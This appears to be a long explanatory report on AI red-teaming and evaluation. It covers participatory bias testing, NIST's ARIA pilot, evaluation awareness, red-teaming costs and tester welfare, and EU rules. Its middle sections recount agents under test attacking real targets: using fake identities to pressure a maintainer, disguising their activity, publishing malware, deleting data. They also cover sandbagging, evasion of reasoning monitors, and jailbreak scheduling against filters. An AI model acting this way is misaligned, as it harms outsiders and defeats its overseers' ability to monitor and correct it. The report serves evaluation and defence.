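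The best support for their view comes from an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how experts from nine Asian countries first met online to decide which biases mattered most in each country. India's participants added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The participants therefore helped define the harms as well as look for them, which the visitors to DEF CON could not do.

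In the in-person part, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models while acting as ordinary users. They flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. About 86% of the accepted cases took only one message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. A tester who tried only insults might have missed that pattern.

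IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use, but its exercise can't show how common it is. Participants asked questions an ordinary user might ask, but they scored points for getting biased answers. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases, though IMDA notes that this partly reflects which languages the testers spoke best. Annotators also rejected about 40% of the flagged responses. Some of those were probably weak submissions, but others may reflect the kind of disagreement Friedler and colleagues warn about.

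A second exercise, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. In one comparison from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data in English. The same app revealed the data immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer. This is one participant's experience with one app, but the full report also found more pronounced weaknesses in regional languages, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. The email assistant's developer could greatly overestimate how safe the assistant is for customers in Cambodia by testing only in English.

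These exercises are good evidence that a wider range of testers finds harms that a narrower one would miss. But participants in both tested models or apps that already existed, so the exercises don't address the objection that the public is involved too late.

Red-teaming findings help other developers only if someone publishes them. At a security conference in Virginia in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The US government did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons.

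### Testing the same application in three ways

The Virginia exercise was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme that combines three kinds of test. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people normally use it.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. A TV guide had to avoid revealing spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid stating false information with confidence.

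For model testing, NIST used a short list of set questions. Red-teamers tried to break each application's rules, while field testers used it to plan a meal or a trip, for example, and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also reviewed conversations from all three kinds of test. NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is worse:

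| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

*The scores can't rank the applications, because each one did a different task.*

Each application's worst score came from a different kind of test. The meal planner's came from model testing, which used eight prompts about a Fourth of July barbecue with changing requirements, such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease. The annotators found serious problems with the answers, but field testers were fairly satisfied with the meals they planned.

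*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the gap. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may have handled automated prompts poorly, or the set prompts may have been unlike real use. Users' oversights can't explain the whole gap, because the annotators also scored the field conversations much better than the model tests (3.56 against 6.30). But such oversights would matter for safety, since someone with coeliac disease might like a recipe without realising that one of the sauces contains wheat.

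In field testing, users found the TV guide unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, although they didn't report seeing spoilers. An attack would probably have missed this problem. Users may have been dissatisfied because the guide withheld too much, which NIST also counts as breaking the rules, but the scores alone can't confirm this. A red team that measured only how many spoilers it could extract might have considered such caution a success.

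The travel planner got its worst score in red-teaming. All three applications also scored worse on rule-breaking in red-teaming than in field testing, so people trying to cause failures apparently caused more than ordinary users encountered. The set questions had already exposed some rule-breaking in each application. They exposed no out-of-date information in the travel planner, but annotators found some in its conversations with red-teamers and field testers.

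The pilot shows why the three methods can complement each other, but it was too small to give a good estimate of how often people would come to harm. The published examples draw on the views of 51 red-teamers and only 19 field testers. If a problem affected 1 user in 100, there would be an 83% chance that none of the 19 would encounter it. The scores also have no margins of uncertainty. In 111 of 741 judgements, annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule, even though the rules were clearly defined.

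NIST wants field tests with many participants to show how often an application helps or harms people, and which people it helps or harms. For the email assistant, that might take several hundred users who work in different languages and have different jobs. The researchers would also need to check the messages the assistant sent, since a satisfied user may not know that it agreed to the wrong date. They would have to go back to the same users months later to detect dependence on the assistant.

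## Does a model under test behave as it will in use, and is the test itself safe?

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, so a clean result is weak evidence that it will behave well in use. Testing capable agents can also cause harm. In 2026, several agents acted against real people and companies while trying to complete a test.

Suppose the email assistant's developer wants to know whether the assistant ever hides its mistakes. The developer fills a mailbox with invented messages, causes the assistant to book the wrong day, and checks whether it tells the user. If every sender's address ends in "example.com", a capable model may work out that the mailbox is fake and admit the mistake every time, even though it might not admit it to a real user.

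In a test of conduct like this one, evaluation awareness can lead a model to behave better than it would in use. In a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, it may lead a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Either effect makes the model look safer than it is. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* also separates tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

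### Why clean results suffer most

Suppose the assistant would hide 2% of its mistakes in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and always admits its mistakes in those. It would then hide only 0.2% of its mistakes during testing. A developer who ran 500 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no hidden mistakes, and would then use the 3/*n* rule to put the harm rate below 0.6%, less than a third of the real figure. If the assistant recognised none of the tests, the chance of 500 clean results would be about 0.004%.

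Running more tests doesn't solve this. If the assistant recognised every test, evaluators would learn nothing from a million clean results about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Kaur argues more generally that if a model follows one policy whenever it infers a test, that policy limits how much evaluators can learn from all the results together.

The same doubt applies to real null results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. How well this result predicts the models' behaviour in a real lab depends partly on whether they believed the simulated one was real.

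A successful attack on a safeguard is stronger evidence. If a red team gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the instructions exist whether or not the model recognised the test, and an attacker who sends the same messages will probably get them too. A model that suspects a test may refuse more often, so the red team could miss some jailbreaks that would work in use. Limits outside the model, such as a rule on where the assistant may send mail, don't depend on what the model suspects.

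A failure in a test of conduct is harder to interpret, because the model may have acted badly after concluding, perhaps correctly, that nothing in the test was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "simulation awareness" from a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct. A test can overestimate misbehaviour in use if the model thinks the situation is simulated, and underestimate it if the model suspects its conduct is being tested.

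### How often do models notice?

Researchers at AISI gave eight models a set of 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
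| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look far safer than it does, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. The later models' private reasoning raised the possibility much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs.

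GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may be too high for real use, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tools' results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate was 0%, but it might have gone further in an easier exercise, because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back.

Anthropic built a similar simulation and got very different numbers. It reports that in 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and used testing software to try to draw out bad behaviour. The figure for Opus 5 was 1% in one simulation and 31% in the other, so neither is a forecast of what it would do in use.

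Estimates of test awareness also depend on how researchers measure it. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its unprompted reasoning. Asking may have prompted that answer, so 45% could be too high, but 2% could be too low because models don't write down everything that influences them.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity instead. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each record of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of records for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%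 for Opus 5.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers have to vary the signs of a test and see whether the model's actions change. Whether it writes something like "this may be a test" doesn't reliably show whether its behaviour has changed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Some runs began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without it and 7% with it.

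The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It covers one artificial task, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as leaving it to notice. Still, it measures a change in the model's behavior. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema found little or no estimate of either in Anthropic's system card. Rerunning the same audits with the internal signal of awareness suppressed could provide one.

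AISI tried to make a test more realistic by starting from the record of a real incident in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a software project while writing that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers cut the record off just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work to include signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with software imitating the internet.

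After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise when asked. Yet it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's answers about the maintainer were therefore a poor guide to its actions. Five other models also often attacked after acknowledging the harm, though for some, the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

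Anthropic corrected itself on the same point. In July, it suggested that Claude had attacked real targets in other tests because Claude believed they were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

In one of those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. Anthropic replayed the record with different clues added:

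| Added clue | Runs in which the model engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

*In most of the remaining cases with the banner, the model only read information.*

Adding realism made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised the company as real and assumed the exercise covered it. A tester who varied only the realism would have missed the clue that affected the model's behaviour.

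### What helps, and how far

A test that resembles real use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes the institute's RealityTest benchmark, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked in the ways real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. This approach suits short conversations, but realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because everything an agent can reach has to be convincing. An agent that AISI placed in an isolated environment in early 2026 identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

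Even a test based on a real event can look fake to the model. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated. Tests based on past use also cover few new situations. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

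Examining a model's internal activity can reveal awareness that doesn't appear in its output. But outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them access, and the readings are hard to interpret. Anthropic says its readings only "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but less dependable. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when testers had told them to try.

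Testers can also compare a model's behaviour before and after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for wider internal use. The comparison comes too late to prevent the first failures, and somebody still has to find them. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed a set of records that contained another incident. Its next search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

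Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance by comparing a suspicious score with other evidence of the same ability. If a model fails easy programming tasks in a hacking test but writes harder programs for customers, the test has probably underestimated its ability. The reason may remain unclear, as it did when GPT-5.1 wrote weak attacks against itself in Kang and colleagues' study. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting underperformance, but a method that detects it in models trained to underperform may not detect it in a model that underperforms for other reasons.

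### Tests that reached real people

The July 2026 incident began during a routine test in which UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a target, such as a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

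In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

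UK AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The activity started on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test or told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible within its limits, though some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

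AISI's agents had internet access by design. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, there was no internet access according to the instructions, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

| Model | What it did during the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a company's database |
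| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, but stopped on realising that its surroundings were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command for ending the test didn't work. The agent tried to stop seven more times.

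OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and compromised accounts at four other services, according to TechSpot. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of models "breaking out of the test lab". When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with US models, their safeguards got in the way, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed that some of its models had also hacked a real target after Irregular, an outside tester, mistakenly gave them internet access.

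UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It could then resume most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic also set requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards, and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate.

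Some of the official response came from within the British government, which AISI is part of. The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI rebuild its defences. In the US, Callahan reports in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, said AISI's findings made the bill more urgent.

### Containing an agent under test

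According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Misbehaviour is common enough to plan for, since every model in AISI's hacking tests tried at least sometimes to cheat by breaking the rules or going outside the exercise. The access controls and monitoring that protect customers may not help during testing, because testers often switch them off or work in a separate environment.

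Before testing the email assistant as an agent, its developer should therefore:

- use invented mailboxes and a mail server that can't deliver to outside addresses, and check from inside the environment that nothing else is reachable
- give the agent only temporary logins that work nowhere else, and wipe everything it leaves behind before the next run
- state which systems the test covers, and confirm that the agent can complete the task within them
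- have software watch the agent's actions live, with the power to halt the run, and make sure that both the agent and the staff can stop it.

The developer should test the monitor too. Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours per run, so a review the next morning could come too late. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor given the model's reasoning along with its actions flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning included claims that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

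Tighter isolation makes a test easier for an agent to recognize, because the agent can't reach the real internet. AISI wants finer controls that keep some realism, such as letting an agent reach only the outside services it needs. For the email assistant, the developer could allow read-only access to a public map or train timetable while keeping all outgoing mail inside the test. If the only way to make a test convincing is to let the agent write to real strangers, the developer should accept a less convincing test.

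## How should an organisation with limited resources choose?

An organisation with limited resources should first reduce what its system can access. It should then pay for red-teaming only if an important question is still open and someone can act on the answer.

### Seven questions to ask in order

Suppose a firm of 40 people wants to rent the email assistant from a supplier. Before booking any tests, it should work through these questions:

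1. Who will use the system, and for what? The list should include uses the firm doesn't intend but can foresee, such as staff asking the assistant for legal advice.
2. What is the worst harm that could plausibly follow, including harm to people outside the firm?
3. What can the system reach? The firm should list every mailbox, file store and tool, and remove whatever users don't need.
4. Can someone undo the harm? A wrong meeting date takes a minute to correct, but nobody can recall a leaked salary list. Actions that can't be undone may need a delay or an approval step.
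5. What has the supplier already tested, and on which version?
6. Which question is still open? "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to test. "Can a stranger's email get an invoice past the approval step?" is specific enough.
7. Who can act on the answer? The firm should name someone who can change a permission, pay for a repair or delay the launch.

People who know the firm's work can probably decide in a day what the system will be used for, what harm it could do and which permissions it needs, and their answers may make a test unnecessary. A firm that skips this step could spend £40,000 looking for ways to misuse a permission that nobody needed.

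If a supplier says that outside experts tested its model, the firm should ask how long they had and which problems remain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Even a thorough test of the model won't cover the firm's own mailboxes and approval rules. Ofcom considers it particularly important to red-team the finished application when the model's developer doesn't share its full results.

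The right method depends on what the firm still needs to learn. To learn how often the assistant gets dates wrong, the firm needs to test it on a fixed set of ordinary requests. To learn whether a stranger can get around the approval step, the firm needs red-teaming. A field test would show whether staff read the approval messages. If the assistant runs on a weak model, the firm can skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks.

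### When not to commission a red team

A firm shouldn't commission red-teaming if nobody has the time or authority to fix what the testers find. It would be paying for a list of weaknesses, which could leak. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after red-teaming, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch.

There are other good reasons to wait:

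- The firm will launch on the same day whatever the testers find.
- It already knows about a serious flaw and hasn't fixed it.
- The supplier is about to replace the model.
- The system is an agent, and the firm has no isolated environment to test it in.

Ofcom advises firms to reserve time and money for repairs. If an exercise produces 12 findings and each takes an engineer three days to fix and retest, the firm needs 36 days of engineering time on top of the testing.

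The firm should also decide in advance which findings it would act on. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 messages to trigger, because ordinary users don't behave that way. Leaving such a weakness unfixed may be reasonable if it sometimes makes a chatbot rude, but not if it lets someone steal invoices, because a thief has good reason to keep sending messages.

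### What red-teaming costs

In 2024, Ofcom found that no firm published the full cost of a red-team exercise, so it estimated the cost of a fictional one. A large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. It tests whether the chatbot will produce harmful content about eating disorders. The work takes 12 people a total of 143 person-days:

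| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

The team has an AI specialist, an eating disorder specialist and ten technologists. They write the first prompts by hand and use a language model to expand them to 10,000. Running the attacks takes 38% of the time, so automating that stage further would still leave most of the work to do.

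At an assumed £400 a day for pay and overheads, 143 person-days cost about £57,000. Ofcom leaves out the cost of fixing any problems found. It also leaves out computing, which it expects to be a minor cost for most services. The estimate covers one kind of harm in a firm's first exercise, and later exercises should be cheaper. Ofcom asked readers whether the figures matched real exercises, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

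The few published figures from real exercises are now old. According to Ofcom, OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each and apparently paid them about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total fees. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour in an eight-month exercise. Meta hired 350 people, including about 20 of its own staff, to test Llama 2.

A small firm can do much less and still learn something. Ofcom says one person looking at a handful of harms can count as a red team. Testers don't always need to be AI experts either. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each flaw they found in its AI features. A member of its safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters.

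Consultancies' advertised prices are useful for deciding which firms to contact, but not for setting a budget, because "AI red-teaming" may mean two days of typing prompts at one firm and a month of attacks on the whole system at another. A usable quote would state the number of days, the testers' expertise, the system version and tools they will attack, and whether the price includes a second test after repairs.

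### The strain on testers

Some testers have to read and write disturbing material. To check whether a model will produce racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt a white supremacist's views and coded language. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this differs from moderating social media because the tester helps create the material. They cite research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

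People may feel distress even when they know the other party is a machine. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. These signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

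Nobody knows how common lasting harm is among red-teamers. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, found little empirical research on red-teamers' wellbeing. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes such research as limited. Anthropic's early crowdworkers felt positive about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues, but other red-teamers did not.

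Simple precautions to protect testers cost little compared with the exercise itself. Organisers can warn testers about the content, let them choose topics or drop out, and schedule breaks. The option to drop out is of little use to contractors who would lose their pay. Snap and its contractor HackerOne blurred explicit images until a tester chose to see them. Gillespie and colleagues think that support from other people doing the same work may be among the most effective measures. They also caution that stigma can keep people from using on-call therapists, so an event where nobody used them may still have harmed testers.

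Long sessions also make the results worse. One person told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Reading all 10,000 responses in Ofcom's example at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, so the firm should plan for at least three reviewers.

Automation removes only part of this burden, because somebody still has to check the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that reviewing software-written attacks exposed the researchers to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They concluded that people who review such attacks face exposure similar to that of people who red-team by hand.

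### Spending a fixed number of automated attempts

A firm without the resources to try every known attack has to decide which to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this problem with a library of 30 jailbreak methods. For each harmful request, software made up to five attempts, stopping at the first success.

Starting with the attacks that had worked best in the past was far better than choosing at random. Against GPT-5.2, this approach succeeded within five attempts for 77% of requests, compared with 19% for a random order. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attempt succeeded 92% of the time, so more attempts would have added little.

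The ranking worked much less well once the researchers added Llama Guard, a filter that looks for unsafe text. They compared it with orders that also used other information:

| What determined the order | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77% | 19% |
| Past success and a language model's advice | 79% | 28% |
| Past success and results so far | 77.6% | 25.4% |
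| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

*Share of requests to GPT-5.2 for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.*

Much of the fall from 77% to 19% may be due to the filter blocking attacks, since even the best order of attacks reached only 34.6%. But part of it came from trying the wrong attacks. With the filter on, the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most successful.

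The researchers used a standard method called Thompson sampling to learn from results so far. The software gives each attack a starting count of successes and failures based on its past record. An attack that used to work 60% of the time starts with four successes and three failures. Before each request, the software draws a random success rate for every attack from the range that its counts make plausible, then tries the attacks with the highest draws first. If the 60% attack then fails three times, its counts become four and six. It will usually rank lower after that, but the software will still try it occasionally.

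This bookkeeping requires almost no resources. Asking a language model for advice used about 12,000 extra tokens (pieces of text) per request, though software could reuse about 90% of the text it sent. The advice hardly seems worth the extra tokens for a system with no added filter, where the gain was about two percentage points, but it helped more when there was a filter.

A firm with a fixed budget should therefore start with attacks that worked on similar systems, keep its safeguards switched on, and reorder the attacks as results come in. It should also keep some money for human testers, because all 30 attacks were already known and reordering them would not reveal a new kind.

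### Is the exercise worth its cost?

An organisation can roughly estimate the value of a red-team exercise by multiplying the chance that a serious flaw exists, the chance of finding it, the chance of fixing it, and the loss avoided. If that value exceeds the cost of the exercise, the exercise is likely to pay for itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm with the email assistant thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw that lets strangers take invoices. If the flaw exists, the firm thinks testers have a 60% chance of finding it, and that a flaw they find has an 80% chance of being fixed. The firm expects to lose £500,000 if the flaw stays. Red-teaming would therefore reduce its expected loss by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × £500,000, or £72,000, and is worth doing if testing and repairs cost £40,000.

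But an engineer could first restrict the assistant to sending invoices to registered addresses, which would cost £5,000. If this removes 90% of the exposure, the same exercise is worth only £7,200.

| What the firm does | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £0 | £150,000 |
| Red-teaming and repairs | £40,000 | £72,000 | £78,000 |
| Permission change | £5,000 | £135,000 | £15,000 |
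| Permission change, then red-teaming and repairs | £45,000 | £142,200 | £7,800 |

The three probabilities are guesses, so the firm should try others. Before the permission change, the exercise is worth £24,000 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and £144,000 with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, so the firm can't be sure that red-teaming alone would be worth its cost. After the change, the exercise is worth only £2,400 to £14,400, which is less than it costs, so the advice to change the permission first holds with either set of guesses.

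The calculation so far counts only the firm's own losses. If the thief would also take £2 million from the firm's customers, the exercise is worth £360,000 before the permission change and £36,000 after it. The second figure is close enough to £40,000 for the firm to reconsider.

Averages can also mislead, because a 1% chance of losing £50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £500,000 but could close the firm. The calculation also leaves out injuries and the strain on testers. It assigns no value to a good test that finds nothing, even though that result might justify giving the assistant a useful new permission.

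### Four cases

The same questions lead to different choices for different systems. The table gives a starting point for each case.

| System | First measure | Role of red-teaming | What else it needs | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm's question-answering chatbot | Give it public documents only | A day or two by the firm's own staff | A fixed set of real questions, and regular reading of live answers | The model changes, or the chatbot gets access to customer records |
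| Hospital's record summariser | Let it read but not change records, and link each statement to its source | A narrow test for hidden instructions and leaks between patients | Clinicians' checks on typical records, then a field test | A new model, department or type of record, or a near miss |
| Agent that can make payments | Enforce a cap and a list of payees outside the model | Attacks on the whole system before the firm raises the cap | Monitoring that can stop payments, and daily account checks | A higher cap, a new tool or a new model |
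| Frontier model, meaning one of the most capable | Restrict access until testing is complete | A large exercise with internal, external and automated attackers | Tests of dangerous abilities, monitoring, and protection of the weights | Before a material change, after a serious incident, and at regular intervals |

Suppose the chatbot belongs to a bicycle shop with eight staff and answers questions about deliveries and returns. It has never had customer records, so it can't leak them, but a wrong answer can still be expensive. Gillespie and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's incorrect claim about a customer's ticket. That customer wasn't trying to make the chatbot fail, so the shop should spend most of its effort checking answers to perhaps 200 real questions. Two staff could then spend two days trying to get the chatbot to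 promise refunds or insult customers.

For the hospital, the main danger is an ordinary mistake, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy. If this happens in 1 in 500 summaries and the hospital produces 1,000 a day, two patients a day are at risk. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 500, clinicians would need to check about 1,500 typical summaries and find no such omission. At five minutes each, this would take 125 hours. Checking summaries is a better use of their time than inventing attacks, though someone should still test whether a hidden instruction in a referral letter can change a summary. Until the hospital has these results, clinicians should check allergies and medicines in the original record.

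Of the three smaller systems, the payment agent has the strongest case for red-teaming because it attracts thieves. Even so, the organisation should cap the agent's payments first. With a limit of £1,000 a day and daily account checks, a thief might take £2,000 before someone notices. With the probabilities in the earlier example, a £40,000 exercise pays for itself only if the loss at stake is above about £278,000, so one firm with a low cap may not need the exercise yet. A supplier that sells the agent to 1,000 firms probably does, because a thief could use the same trick on all of them and take £2 million.

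A frontier developer can't use the sum in this way, because most of the possible losses would fall on other people and nobody can estimate them well. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a more useful guide to how much testing to do. It lists red-teaming alongside benchmarks, studies of what people can do with the model, and other methods, and calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It says evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also says developers should normally bring in independent evaluators.

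The code also offers a way to reduce retesting. Developers run light automated tests at planned points, and repeat the full assessment if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons could include new tools, further training, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Developers also send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They can rely partly on earlier work if a new model scores no higher than an already assessed one on relevant benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect more risk.

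### Where the law decides

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires some developers to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of evaluating their models. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Red-teaming alone would not satisfy the law, because these providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

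The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, obtaining access to models and requiring developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

CSET notes that the code of practice is voluntary. Developers may use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Those that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Under the code, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Smaller developers can submit less detailed reports about their models.

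According to the European Commission, only a few companies have these duties. The bicycle shop and the hospital would not normally be among them if they rent a model from someone else. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, so keeping a powerful model private may not exempt its developer.

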